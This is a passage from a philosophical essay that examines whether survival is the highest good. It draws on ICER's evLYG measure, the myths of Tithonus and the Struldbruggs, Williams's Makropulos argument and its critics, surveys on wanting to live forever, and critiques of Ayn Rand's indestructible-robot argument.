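ICER could reply that its measure doesn't force anyone to live through two terrible years. Its framework is meant for population-wide policies, and ICER explicitly leaves decisions about individual care to other tools. An insurer may decide to pay for a drug because of its high evLYG, but each patient can still refuse it. If everyone who would hate the added years refuses the drug, only people who want those years will take it, and it is reasonable to count the years as a gain.

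This is a good defence of the policy, and it makes the evLYG much less dangerous than medical vitalism. But the defence depends on patients' preferences, which the measure leaves out. If the patient in the example refuses, she gives up 1.702 evLYG. As in Cowart's case, we can't tell from her right to refuse whether she has chosen badly or the measure is wrong about what is good for her.

Some patients cannot refuse treatment because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, and their families and doctors may see an insurer's coverage of a drug as a reason to use it. Some treatments, such as a one-time gene therapy, cannot be reversed. A patient may accept one hoping for good years and learn what the added years are like only when it is too late to refuse.

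The measure also affects people who are never offered the drug. Suppose a hospital could spend the same money on a pain clinic that would raise five patients' scores from 0.3 to 0.6 for a year. The clinic's evLYG would be 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, less than the drug's 1.702, so the hospital would buy the drug and the patients would stay in pain. If the woman then refuses the drug, she avoids the two years she dreaded, but the clinic still does not open unless the hospital reconsiders.

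## Endless life with and without ageing: Tithonus, the Struldbruggs and Elina Makropulos

The cases so far added days, months or decades to a life that would end anyway. Writers have also imagined lives that never end, and most of the characters who get one come to regret it.

In the Homeric *Hymn to Aphrodite*, a Greek poem from around the seventh century BC, Eos, the goddess of dawn, loves a Trojan prince named Tithonus and asks Zeus to let him live forever. Zeus agrees, but Eos has forgotten to ask for youth. When Tithonus's hair turns grey, she stops sleeping with him, though she goes on feeding him. Eventually he cannot move his arms or legs, so she shuts him in a room, where he babbles on.

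Jonathan Swift gave the same misfortune to a small class of people in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). On the island of Luggnagg, a few babies are born with a red spot over the left eyebrow, a sign that they will never die. When Gulliver hears of these Struldbruggs, he says that in their place he would get rich, learn everything and become an oracle to the nation. His hosts then explain that Struldbruggs age like anyone else and envy the dead whenever they see a funeral. At eighty they are legally dead, and their heirs take their property. At ninety they have no teeth, hair or sense of taste. They cannot read, because they forget the start of a sentence before they reach the end, and after two hundred years the language has changed so much that they can hardly talk to their neighbours.

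If a longer life is always better for the person who lives it, Eos greatly benefited Tithonus by obtaining endless life for him without endless youth, and a Struldbrugg of 900 is far better off than a neighbour who died contented at 85. ICER's evLYG gives every added year a weight of 0.851, so it would value a year that Tithonus spent shut away in old age as highly as a year of youth.

Most people who campaign for longer lives would say they never wanted endless life with ageing. Cheng and Gries ask for a healthy lifespan without limit. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, says that a treatment that kept people alive in severe decline would count as life extension, but that advocates generally want more years in which people can enjoy the things that make life worthwhile.

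It is sensible to want youth as well as endless life, but this revises the survival-based theory. In ordinary medicine, a defender of survival can value health as a means to a longer life. Tithonus will live forever whether he is healthy or not, so youth would not lengthen his life. Anyone who thinks Eos should have asked for youth values it for some other reason.

People may reject these two gifts and still prefer frailty to death. The philosopher John Harris, in a lecture published as *Intimations of Immortality* (2002), cites the choices of terminally ill cancer patients as evidence that many people will accept a good deal of pain for a little more time. However, in a survey reported in National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64 per cent of Americans said they would prefer a shorter life free of physical and mental decline to a longer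 one with the frailty of old age. A person might accept a year of frailty to meet a grandchild but dread a thousand years of it.

### Immortality with no way out

The Struldbruggs' lives are bad both because they age and because they cannot end their lives. Immortality can be conditional, meaning that a person does not age or die of disease but can still die in an accident or end her own life, or unconditional, meaning that nothing can kill her.

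Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, call these medical and true immortality. They think medical immortality is the only kind people could reasonably hope for outside religion, since it is hard to see how any medicine could help someone survive a direct hit from a nuclear bomb.

Conditional immortality would eventually end in death. The biologist Steven Austad estimated how long people would live if they kept the death rate of 11-year-olds, who have outgrown the diseases of infancy and have not yet reached those of old age. Harris reports Austad's estimate as an average of 1,200 years, while in 2010 Austad put the average lifespan of someone immune to ageing and disease at 5,775 years. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,200 a year, about half would be dead after 830 years, and only about 1 in 4,200 would reach the age of 10,000. However small the yearly risk is, the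 chance of living forever is zero as long as the risk does not shrink.

A survival-maximising theory implies that unconditional immortality is better than immortality a person can end. It also implies that losing the ability to die is no loss, because on this view that ability is only the power to give up the highest good.

But being able to die limits how badly an immortal life can go. A conditional immortal who falls into unbearable pain can die, so at worst she lives too long by the years she takes to decide. An unconditional immortal could lie under a collapsed mountain for a million years, or drift in space after the Sun has destroyed the Earth, and still have an endless life ahead of her. She could want protection against such a future even if she thought it unlikely.

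Swift's Struldbruggs did not consent to immortality because they were born with it, and in the Greek myth Eos never asked Tithonus what he wanted. In Tennyson's poem *Tithonus* (1860), he asks for immortality himself, then begs to return it and remembers a saying that "The Gods themselves cannot recall their gifts." His consent was genuine, but he gave it as a young man who did not know what it would be like to wither and never die, and he cannot withdraw it. People usually keep the right to withdraw from arrangements that control their whole lives. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. An irrevocable choice of immortality is similar, except that slavery ends when the slave dies.

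The loss might matter even to someone who never wants to die. John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see. He wakes and is glad to stay, but he is not free to leave. An immortal who loves every century of her life is in the same position. Her situation is hardly terrible, and people may disagree about whether she has lost anything important. If she has, a theory based only on the length of her life cannot explain what it is.

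A defender could answer that having the option to die is dangerous. Dax Cowart tried to kill himself several times before the years he came to love, and a person who lives for thousands of years will have many terrible months in which she might try too. This is a good reason for an immortal to want a delay, such as a rule that nobody could end her life until she had asked for it every year for ten years. But it is not a reason to give up the option altogether, since after ten years of asking she probably isn't acting on impulse.

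The longevity campaigners have reason to agree. Cheng condemns involuntary death in a speech, and Friedman objects to dying at a time he did not choose. If such a death is wrong because the person did not choose it, a life she cannot choose to end is wrong for the same reason.

### Elina Makropulos refuses the elixir

The harder question is whether an endless life would still be bad for someone who stayed young and could choose to die. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it would, and based his argument on Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case* (1922), which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera.

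Elina Makropulos's father, a physician at a sixteenth-century court, tests an elixir of life on her. Each dose works for three hundred years. She spends that time as a singer, using a series of names with the initials E.M. She has many lovers and does not care about her descendants. When the play begins, the elixir is wearing off. Hektoen International (2026), a journal of medical humanities, describes her as lonely, bored and sure that life has no meaning, but still afraid to die. In the end she refuses a second dose, and a young woman destroys the formula. Williams gave Elina's age as 342 and said she had been 42 for three hundred years, but the philosopher Connie Rosati later pointed out that she is 337 in the play.

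In "The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality" (1973), Williams claimed that her boredom was no accident of her temperament. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only if she has categorical desires, which are desires for things that make her want to be alive to get them or bring them about.
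2. If her character stays the same, an endless life will sooner or later use up everything that such a character can care about.
3. If her character changes enough for new things to interest her, she cannot now look forward to that life as a way of getting what she wants from living.
4. So no endless life could go on giving her a reason to live it.

Most desires are what Williams called conditional, meaning that a person has them only on the assumption that she will be alive. A woman who wants her life to end may still want a painkiller for tonight, but the painkiller is not a reason to live until tonight. Wanting to finish a symphony or to see a daughter grow up can be a categorical desire, one that gives a person a reason to go on living. For most people such desires are so strong that the question of whether to go on living never comes up.

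Williams thought that anyone with categorical desires has reason to regard death as an evil, because it prevents her from satisfying them. Most people of seventy still have plenty of these desires, so his argument is not a case for dying at that age. Elina lived more than four times as long. He concluded that death tends to come either too early or too late. This is a problem for a survival-based theory, on which death cannot come too late, and equally for the view that the present human lifespan is about right.

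### A life with pleasures but no projects

If Williams is right that people need categorical desires, survival is not the highest good, since it is worth having only for the sake of something else. But his requirement may be too strong.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer argues in *Life Is Good* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that a life can be worth continuing even when the person has no projects left. A dog has no plans for the future, but an early death is bad for it because it loses pleasures it would have had. A person without projects could similarly go on enjoying her dinner. Fischer compares her to a passenger on a long flight with nothing to read but the in-flight magazine. The passenger is bored enough to do the crosswords and look forward to the food, but would not prefer the plane to explode.

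The passenger is a poor test, though, because he will return to his life when the plane lands. Fischer acknowledges this and says he would choose the endless version too, rather than never be conscious again, but it is not obvious that most people would.

The dog is the better example, since its pleasures are worth having even when it has no arrival to look forward to. It suggests that a categorical desire is not strictly necessary. This weakens Williams's argument less than it seems to, because Elina has lost her pleasures as well as her projects. Singing and silence are the same to her. Fischer concedes that boredom can become so extreme that a person enjoys nothing, and that such a life would not be worth choosing. So he and Williams agree about Elina but disagree about whether everyone would end up like her. Neither thinks that being alive is enough in an endless life with no goods in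 it.

The American philosopher Douglas MacLean disputes, for a different reason, the idea that a reason to live makes a longer life better. His *Longevity* (2024) sees no reason why interest in living should ever run out, given enough projects and long enough gaps between readings of *Pride and Prejudice*. He thinks Williams underestimated how much people enjoy trivial pursuits. But he denies that satisfying this interest always adds to the value of a life. In his example, Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, and living six years longer did not make Tillie's life better. Similarly, he says, discovering one more Rembrandt self-portrait would not make Rembrandt a greater artist.

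If that is right, survival-based theories fail even when immortality brings no suffering. An immortal could enjoy every century of her life, yet the centuries after the first might not make it any better.

MacLean's examples are good evidence about what people admire in a life when they look back on it, but weaker evidence about what is good for the person living it. Suppose Tillie's last six years were happy and Joe would have enjoyed six more. Most people who loved Joe would wish, for his sake, that he had had them, even though they would not mention those extra years in his obituary.

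### Whether new things run out

*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception*, which defends the desirability of eternal life, separates two assumptions behind Williams's claim that a fixed character will exhaust its interests. The first is that people need new kinds of experience to avoid intolerable boredom. The second is that only a finite number of kinds are open to any person. On these assumptions, an endless life must eventually run out of new kinds of experience.

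Timothy Chappell, a British philosopher, doubts that the number of different experiences a person can have is finite. If someone climbs the same mountain twice by the same route in different weather, whether she has repeated herself or done something new depends on how she describes it. The paper replies on Williams's behalf that Elina, who has fallen in love with smooth, wealthy men of many nations, would not care that she has never tried a smooth, wealthy Australian. There may be endless ways to describe an experience as new, but only a finite number of differences that matter to her.

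Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that Williams's supporters picture life as a library with a fixed stock of books, which a reader with enough time must finish. But people keep writing novels, so someone who had read every good one would find that there were new ones to read. New diseases also keep appearing, so a medical researcher would not run out of work. And many people are most interested in other people, whose number is not fixed either. This reply is strong as long as new people keep appearing and the world keeps changing, but it is weaker for someone who lives among a fixed group of immortals.

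Their more basic objection is that people do not always need novelty. Fischer distinguishes pleasures a person exhausts after a few times from those she can repeat indefinitely if she spaces them out, such as good food, music and sex. The philosopher Corliss Lamont observed that he had drunk water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

Lamont loved water because he kept getting thirsty, and the body renews that want every few hours. It also renews hunger and sexual desire. It is less clear that anything renews a taste for Bach. Brian Ribeiro, who shares Williams's view, calls Fischer's discussion "dreadfully myopic" because a pleasure may last a thousand years, or a billion, and still leave an eternity to come. In Julian Barnes's novel *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters* (1989), everyone in heaven gets whatever they want and everyone eventually asks to die. The narrator never tires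 of his breakfast there, but that isn't enough to make him want to stay.

Ribeiro is very confident in his claim about a billion years, but he has lived for only a few decades, and Barnes could have written his fictional chapter differently. Fischer's evidence also comes from ordinary lifetimes, so neither side has observed the kind of life it is arguing about. In the less extreme case they both discuss, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have the advantage, because three hundred years does seem too short to exhaust everything a person might care about.

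The German philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued in "Forever Young?" (2011) that people who hope to stop ageing forget that youth is partly a way of experiencing the world, which comes from not having been in it for long. Medicine might keep a body at 25, but it cannot give a person her first love or first sight of the sea a second time. On this view Elina has aged after all, though her face is unlined. But this is true of everybody, and it proves less than Hauskeller needs. A woman of sixty has lost the freshness of her first concert but may get more out of the music, because she has learned to hear what is going on in it.

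### Boredom and its causes

In "Immortality Without Boredom" (2009), the philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa question the link between repetition and boredom. They distinguish situational boredom, which comes from a particular dull activity and goes away when a person does something else, from habitual boredom, which spreads to everything. Repetition can explain situational boredom, but Elina's boredom is habitual, and they argue that psychologists would not expect too much repetition to cause that kind.

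The paper on eternal life and boredom recounts how the writer Andrew Solomon, during a severe episode of depression, scheduled pleasures he had always enjoyed, such as parties, friends and sex, along with many things he had never tried. None of them helped, which suggests that his problem was not a lack of novelty. Elina has lost everyone she loved in her first lifetime and lies to everyone she meets about who she is, so a woman in her position might well be depressed even at 60.

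The example is also a problem for Fischer, who says that an immortal can avoid boredom by rotating her activities, as a farmer rotates crops. Repeatable pleasures are of no use to a person who has lost the capacity for pleasure, as Solomon had, however he arranges his week.

Fischer asks why an immortal should be any more prone than a mortal to a boredom from which she never recovers. Part of the answer is that small risks accumulate over a longer life. If the chance of falling into permanent misery is 1 in 10,000 each year, the risk over eighty years is less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 years, about 63 per cent of people would have fallen into it, and after 100,000 years, all but about 1 in 22,000. Over an endless life, any constant risk of permanent misery becomes a certainty, whether the cause is boredom or something else.

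The risk might not be constant. If it were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. People might also learn to cure any depression, so that no misery had to be permanent. The arithmetic therefore does not establish Williams's claim that the tedium is inevitable. But an unconditional immortal would be relying on the risk to shrink fast enough, and she could not end her life if she became permanently miserable.

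Gorman, who defends a modified version of Williams's argument, reaches a similar verdict. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This matters much less for a conditional immortal, who can find out by living and choose to die if she turns out to be like Elina.

### Whether a changed person can look forward to her future

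A person could escape boredom by changing. The woman who has had enough of singing might come to love geology and forget most of the songs. Williams thought this would replace one problem with another. He required that the immortal remain the same person throughout, and that she can now see her future life as serving the aims that make her want to survive. A series of very different lives might meet the first requirement but would not meet the second. He mentioned Teiresias, the seer of Greek myth who lived as both a man and a woman, and doubted that a being who lived endless lives of this kind would have any character.

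Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin doubt that staying the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. Ordinary lives seem to support them. A girl of eight wants to own a pony and become an astronaut. At fifty she is a tax lawyer who loves opera and is bored by horses. Her aims at eight gave her no reason to look forward to that life, but if she had died at eight, losing it would have been a large part of what made her death so bad.

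Williams could reply that the girl grows into the lawyer, and that her parents are right to want this for her because people know what growing up is. He could add that nothing comparable connects a woman of forty with what she might be in the year 50,000. This may be true, but the girl's case still shows that a future can be good for someone who cannot yet care about what it contains. A woman may also care at each stage of a long life about the next one, at forty about being fifty and at fifty about being sixty, even if at forty she has no interest in being 50,000.

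The difficulty is greater for a survival-based theory than for Fischer, who can say that the later life is worth having because of the good things in it. A theory that values survival itself needs an account of what must survive. Suppose a treatment kept a woman's body young forever but erased her memory and character every hundred years. She would never be bored for long, and if survival means the survival of her body, this immortality is as good as any other. But most people would probably think that she gained little more than a hundred years of life, and that a series of strangers then lived in her body.

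### Values that may depend on dying

Some philosophers think that an endless life would be bad, or at least unrecognisable, even without boredom. The American philosopher Todd May wrote that he could not be both a novelist and a philosopher, and that an immortal would never face such a choice because "there would always be time". May thinks this would remove a painful kind of regret but also make friendships less serious, since immortal friends could sacrifice less for each other. Martha Nussbaum argued that the intensity with which people bring up a child or love someone depends on knowing that they cannot do so indefinitely many times.

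Samuel Scheffler developed the idea furthest in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). According to an account of the book published by IEET, a technology think tank, he argues that Williams's argument from Elina's boredom is not really about immortality, because it applies as much to a very long life as to an endless one, and Elina had lived for less than 350 years. Scheffler's own argument is about endlessness. To value something is partly to give it priority in the use of limited time, and people understand health, danger, courage and loss as the concerns of creatures who can die. He thinks that if nothing could kill people and time never ran short, much of what they now mean by valuing would lose its point.

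MacLean agrees with part of this. He thinks a project gets some of its value from being chosen over others that a person will never have time for. He adds that people build cathedrals and protect forests partly as a legacy, and that this reason would disappear if everyone now alive lived forever and nobody new were born. If immortality has a drawback, he thinks it is this and not boredom.

These arguments apply mainly to unconditional immortality. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that someone who can still die by driving off a cliff does not have unlimited time and does not know how much she has. Life expectancy in rich countries has risen by decades since 1900 without making people listless, so it is not obvious that a rise to 1,200 years would. The American bioethicist Leon Kass similarly expects longer lives to weaken love and aspiration, but Mosakas finds his worries generally unpersuasive.

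Someone who could never die would still find some things scarce. She could be in only one place at a time, and she could miss things for good, because a friend might move away or change and a glacier might melt. Scheffler can answer that she would feel less urgency about each of them, which is probably right. But people also value things without any thought of the time they have left, as when they laugh at a joke.

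Naomi Tsuruta notes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that most philosophers who discuss the subject have denied that an immortal life would be a human life at all. She criticises their reasons and concludes that such a life can be desirable. Both views could be true, since a life may stop being human in some respects and still be good. If Scheffler's argument succeeds, people cannot easily judge an endless life by their present values. This does not show that such a life would be bad, but it removes the ground for saying, as a survival-based theory must, that it would be better than any other.

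### Johnson's argument from tomorrow

Bryan Johnson thinks the debate starts from a badly chosen question. He told Bankless that people say no when asked whether they want to live forever, because they would be bored or would lose the people they love. He answers that forever is only one tomorrow after another. He also said "Don't Die" is not an effort to create immortality.

Thomas Nagel had already used a more careful version against Williams. He imagined being able to choose, every week, between living another week in good health and dying painlessly in a few minutes. Nagel said he would always choose the week, and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Fischer would choose it too, and says in The Philosophers' Magazine that choosing it every week is equivalent to choosing to live forever.

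Choosing every week to live another week has the same outcome as drinking an irrevocable elixir, but the two choices require different knowledge. Someone who chooses each week needs to know only what the next week will be like, and she can stop when she no longer wants to go on, whereas someone who drinks the elixir has to know now what she will want in every week to come. Nagel's example therefore supports only conditional immortality, in which a person can still choose to die.

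Johnson's version has a further gap. Wanting to live tomorrow does not imply that I will want to live the next day when I get there, and the next, without end. That would need a separate reason to think the desire renews itself every day, and Williams denied that it does. Johnson's confidence that every tomorrow will be interesting rests on less than fifty years of a rich and busy life.

Someone who wants each further day of life need not want to live forever. A man reading a thriller in bed may want one more chapter at the end of every chapter and still not want to be awake at five in the morning. Life is like this only if the extra days do some harm that builds up too slowly to notice on any one day, such as Elina's growing indifference.

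People can also want to go on living without having much reason to. MacLean distinguishes the raw desire to live, which evolution has made extremely strong, from an interest in living, which needs reasons. A mortally injured bird struggles until it dies. At 85, MacLean's mother had Alzheimer's and dismissed any talk of plans more than six months ahead, but she exercised, ate carefully and took her pills every day. She was mostly cheerful, and there was nothing wrong with her wanting to live. But the same desire can keep somebody alive in misery, as it does Čapek's Elina, who is still afraid to die when she has stopped caring about everything else.

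Johnson is right that "forever" is a strange word to put to anyone. People who turn it down may be refusing something they imagine, such as an endless nursing home, that has little to do with what he offers. Polls support him to some extent, since the answers vary a great deal with the question.

### Who says they would live forever

YouGov asked people in Britain whether they would like to live forever if they stopped ageing, could keep their body at whatever age they liked and kept their mental abilities. According to YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, 41 per cent said they would and 42 per cent said they would not. People aged 16 to 24 were no keener, with 39 per cent in favour and 50 per cent against.

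The share is lower when the question doesn't promise health. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on a website that campaigns for longer lives, reports a poll of about 1,200 people in which 19 per cent agreed with "I want to live forever". Another 42 per cent wanted to live longer than normal but not forever, and 23 per cent wanted no more than a normal lifespan. The whole difference can't be attributed to health, because this poll also offered a middle option, which many people who say yes to a plain question about immortality might prefer.

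Researchers at the University of Texas asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that let them live forever at their current age. *Who Wants to Live Forever?* explains that they worded the question to make the pill sound legitimate, effective and painless. Only 33 per cent said yes, and men were more willing than women, according to The Independent's *Only a third of Americans want to live forever*. The survey in National Geographic found that 61 per cent would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could. Pausing ageing was therefore much more popular than living forever, though the pill would also have stopped ageing.

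The Faraday Institute's *Scientific Immortality* (2022) also found that most people do not want to live forever. This counts against Johnson's claim about what everyone wants, though people may feel this way partly because they have accepted that they cannot avoid death.

Some of those who would accept endless life say they would kill for it. In an American poll by YouGov, 42 per cent said that they would live forever if they had the choice. Of those, 23 per cent of the men thought their own endless life might be worth one other person's life, and 14 per cent said they would in theory kill a few million people for it. Among the women, 10 per cent would take one life. Some of the men were surely joking, but their answer would be right if a person's own survival were the highest good.

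## Ayn Rand's indestructible robot

Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would eventually stop being worth living. Ayn Rand's theory seems to imply something stronger, that a being who could not die would have nothing to gain or lose from the start. Rand (1964) set out the theory in "The Objectivist Ethics", an essay that began as a lecture at the University of Wisconsin in 1961. Before asking which values people should hold, she asks why they need values at all. Her answer runs like this:

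1. A value is something that someone acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being that faces an alternative can have values, because otherwise its success or failure would make no difference.
3. The one fundamental alternative is existing or not existing. Only living things face it, because they die unless they act to stay alive.
4. So only living things can have values.
5. People pursue most goals for the sake of further goals, and the series has to end in something that is an end in itself. Only life is such an end.
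6. So each living thing's own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers that life is good, and whatever threatens it is bad.

Rand illustrates the argument with a robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can damage, destroy or change in any way. She says it would have nothing to gain or lose and "could have no interests and no goals".

Most people would probably agree with Rand that this robot has no values. But unlike a person, it cannot die, cannot be hurt, and is not affected by anything that happens. Any of these differences could explain why it has no values. Rand needs the explanation to be that it cannot die, because she concludes that life, rather than pleasure or anything else, is the ultimate value.

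### An immortal who can be hurt

Prometheus, in Greek myth, is a better test. He is immortal, and Zeus chains him to a rock for giving fire to humankind. Every day an eagle eats his liver, which grows back every night, until Heracles eventually kills the eagle. Prometheus never faces the alternative of life or death, so Rand's argument implies that the eagle does him no harm and Heracles does him no good, which seems clearly wrong.

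By the same argument, nothing has value for a human being who becomes unable to die. Suppose a woman loves her daughter, her work as a vet and the taste of peaches, and then takes a pill that makes her death impossible. Her feelings and memories stay the same. If Rand is right, none of these things has any value for her a minute later, and a toothache is not bad for her either. Someone who followed Rand's ethics would work all her life to stay alive, but if she succeeded completely, nothing would have value for her any more, including being alive.

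The woman's case differs from ordinary success, though a defender of Rand might compare it to eradicating a disease, which makes the vaccine worthless. People are happy to stop needing a vaccine because they keep the health it protected. In Rand's theory life itself is the ultimate goal, so the woman has nothing left to be happy about.

The loss would also be strangely sudden. If the woman had one chance in a billion of dying each year, she would still face the alternative of life or death and would keep all her values. If that risk disappeared, she would lose them all without noticing any change.

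The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related problem in "On the Randian Argument" (1971), which Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post opposing him, summarises. Nozick asked how Rand gets from the claim that only living things have values to the claim that life is a value. She might say that having values is valuable, and that life must be valuable because nobody can have values without it. Nozick replied that by the same reasoning cancer is valuable, because nobody would value a cure for cancer if there were no cancer.

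Rand's defender can reply that only what is necessary for every value is itself valuable, so cancer is not valuable. But in Rand's theory, being mortal and destructible is necessary for every value, so mortality would be valuable. A person would then have a reason to protect her own ability to die, although Rand says that whatever threatens life is bad.

The blog post answers that staying alive is difficult, so anyone who does not choose to maintain his life has in effect chosen death. Moen rejects this kind of reasoning. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the ultimate value, also wants to stay alive, because the dead enjoy nothing. If he chose death merely by ranking pleasure above life, then Rand would choose pain by ranking life above pleasure.

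The same blogger sides with Rand but thinks the robot is a poor example because it would break the laws of physics. This objection does not save her argument, because she is making a claim about what having values requires, and an impossible case can test such a claim. He prefers to say that living things, unlike rocks, can have problems. This is more plausible, but Prometheus certainly has a problem even though he cannot die.

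### Whether values need an alternative

Huemer rejects the second step. He says a million dollars would still be valuable if he knew that he was inevitably going to receive it tomorrow. He suspects that Rand confuses what is good with what people ought to choose. Telling someone to choose a thing she cannot avoid is pointless, but that thing can still be good or bad for her. An unavoidable migraine is a better example than the million dollars, because Huemer would still have to choose how to spend the money, while the migraine is bad for the sufferer whatever she does.

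Huemer also denies that only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing. Fire can destroy a house, and a cloud disappears unless it absorbs more water. Rand could reply that a cloud does not act to keep itself going, but this reply does not cover machines that do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real robots, unlike Rand's, can be damaged or destroyed if they work badly, so it makes sense to say they have values.

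The encyclopedia suggests Rand could repair her argument by saying that anything with a function has values, based on what it needs to work well, and that the function of living things is to survive. This deals with ordinary robots, but it makes function, rather than the risk of death, the source of value. The woman who took the pill would keep some of her values on this account, because her eyes could still fail.

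### Moen's two robots and the five-dollar anaesthetic

Moen thinks Rand's robot has no values because it has no feelings. He imagines a robot that will be destroyed unless it acts in certain ways, but that feels nothing. It faces Rand's alternative, yet Moen sees no reason for it to do one thing rather than another, because it would not care what happened. He also imagines a robot that cannot go out of existence but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it clearly has a reason not to burn it down. He concludes that being destructible is neither sufficient nor necessary for having values.

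The robot without feelings is the weaker example. Rand thinks that plants have values, and people do say that drought is bad for an oak, though nobody thinks the oak has feelings. A defender can say the same about the robot. The robot with feelings is much harder to dismiss, because Rand's fourth step fails if even one being that cannot die can have values.

The patient in Moen's anaesthetic case can buy the drug for $5. If she buys it, she will feel a pinprick and wake up after the operation. If she doesn't, nurses will strap her down, and the surgeon will wear earplugs to block out her screams. The operation will go equally well either way, and she will have no psychological problems afterwards.

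Almost everyone would pay $5 for the anaesthetic. This counts against Rand's final step, on which something is good for the patient only if it furthers her life. The anaesthetic does not further her life, and the $5 would buy some food, which does, so if her life were the standard of value, she should keep the money. Because the patient is mortal, her case does not show that an immortal could have values.

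### What pain is for

Rand calls pleasure and pain an "automatic guardian" of life. She notes that the rare children who cannot feel pain do not survive long, because they have no warning when a small cut becomes infected. An indestructible being would not need this protection, so a defender of Rand might argue that it could not feel pain.

Moen replies that indestructible people could still feel pain, even if it were useless to them. He accepts that if people suddenly became indestructible, sentience would gradually disappear, provided that it used resources they could have spent on reproduction. But the first indestructible people would still scream if they put their hands in a fire.

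The function of pain also does not settle why pain is bad, as the condemned prisoner's case showed. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about sex. Sexual desire comes from our capacity to reproduce, but that does not mean people should satisfy it only when they want children, and Rand would agree.

A better defence of Rand concerns the meaning of "value". As Moen explains, she thought that people may use a concept only if they can trace it back to things they have observed. If people get the concept of value from seeing living things act to stay alive, then they misuse it when they apply it where no life is at stake. But Rand says that people first become aware of good and bad through physical pleasure and pain. By her own rule, they can apply the concept wherever there is pleasure or pain, including to Prometheus on his rock. She adds that life determines which sensations are pleasant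 and which are painful, but that is a claim about what causes the sensations.

### Binswanger's letter to Nozick

Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand who taught philosophy at Hunter College, answered Nozick in a long letter in August 1977. When Binswanger called to ask about it, Nozick said he had put it on a big pile of papers and might never get to it. Check Your Premises, the Ayn Rand Society's blog, later published the letter.

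Nozick had asked why someone could not program a machine to value things that make no difference to the machine itself. Binswanger imagines Rand's robot gathering stones into piles and leaving footprints as it walks. He asks what could make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere side effect. In living things, he says, the difference depends on what benefits the organism. A beating heart moves blood and also makes a sound, and moving blood is its function partly because this helps keep the animal alive. Since nothing benefits the robot, he concludes that nothing it does has a goal.

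Nozick had also asked why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and adopt its values. Binswanger replied that one of those arguments would convince the robot that it could not have values. He added that the results of its movements would make no difference to it, because a robot that nothing can affect feels neither pleasure nor pain.

This is a good defence of what Rand says about her own robot. But it depends on the robot being indifferent to everything, and an immortal who can suffer is not. If Moen's robot with feelings piled up stones to build a house, and was miserable when the house fell down, we could easily tell that the house was its goal and that the footprints it left were only a side effect.

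Binswanger could insist that only a benefit to the creature's own life can make an effect a goal. Pacific salmon are a problem for that view, because they swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards. Spawning is as clear a goal as any a fish has, but it does nothing to keep the fish alive.

He also says that Nozick misread Rand, who never wrote about the "prolongation" of life. According to Binswanger, nothing has moral value for a person until she chooses to live, all her obligations depend on that choice, and it makes no sense to say that she ought to make it. This answers the charge that Rand simply assumed a duty to stay alive, but it makes the case of the immortal a bigger problem for Rand's view. The woman who took the pill cannot choose between living and dying, so she would have no moral obligations, and a tyrant who became impossible to kill would likewise be beyond moral criticism.

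The letter also implies that Moen's patient should refuse the anaesthetic. Binswanger says that there is no "spare time" in life, and that any pursuit that takes more from a person's life than it adds is destructive. Like other defenders of literal survival, he could appeal to principles that usually keep people alive, such as avoiding severe pain. But he says that people who could foresee everything would not need such principles and could do whatever most benefited their lives, and Moen's patient knows exactly how the operation will turn out.

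### Den Uyl and Rasmussen's natural end

Den Uyl and Rasmussen, who read Rand as a defender of flourishing, answered Nozick in 1978. They began with Rand's claim that life is an end in itself for every living thing. Since every living thing must be of a particular kind, they concluded that its ultimate value is life as that kind of thing. For human beings, whom they defined as rational animals, this means living by reason. *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (Den Uyl and Rasmussen, 1983) calls this a natural end interpretation of Rand. In a later exchange on Cato Unbound (2010), Rasmussen called the reading that she meant bare survival "most implausible".

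On their view, the woman who took the pill still has values, because she can reason well or badly and be a good or poor friend whether or not she can die. This avoids the unwelcome consequence but gives up much of Rand's argument. Rand's second and third steps were meant to show that the alternative that matters is existing or not existing, but on this view it is living well or living badly. The robot example no longer helps either, since it was supposed to show that a being that cannot die has no values.

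Staff of Ra's *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), a blog post about the 1978 article, argues that the two philosophers make the same kind of switch that Huemer found in Rand, from life as continued existence to life as flourishing. The premise that every living thing belongs to some kind cannot connect these two senses of life. Every human being also lives in some place, but it does not follow that her location determines what a good life is for her.

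Den Uyl and Rasmussen could reply that a creature's kind matters more than its location. A good life for a trout differs greatly from a good life for a camel, largely because of what trout and camels are. This reply is reasonable but needs its own argument, because both animals face the same danger of dying, so that danger cannot explain the difference.

### Long lives that can still end

The transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov agrees with most of Rand's principles but wants people to live indefinitely. Some of Rand's followers object that this would turn human beings into indestructible robots. In an essay for IEET, he replies that their immortality would be only conditional. If they lived long enough, they would have to worry about asteroids and ice ages as well as accidents.

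This reply leaves Rand's argument intact, because her third step requires only that a person might die, not that she will. Conditional immortals would therefore keep their values. The reply does not apply to the woman who took the pill, because she cannot die.

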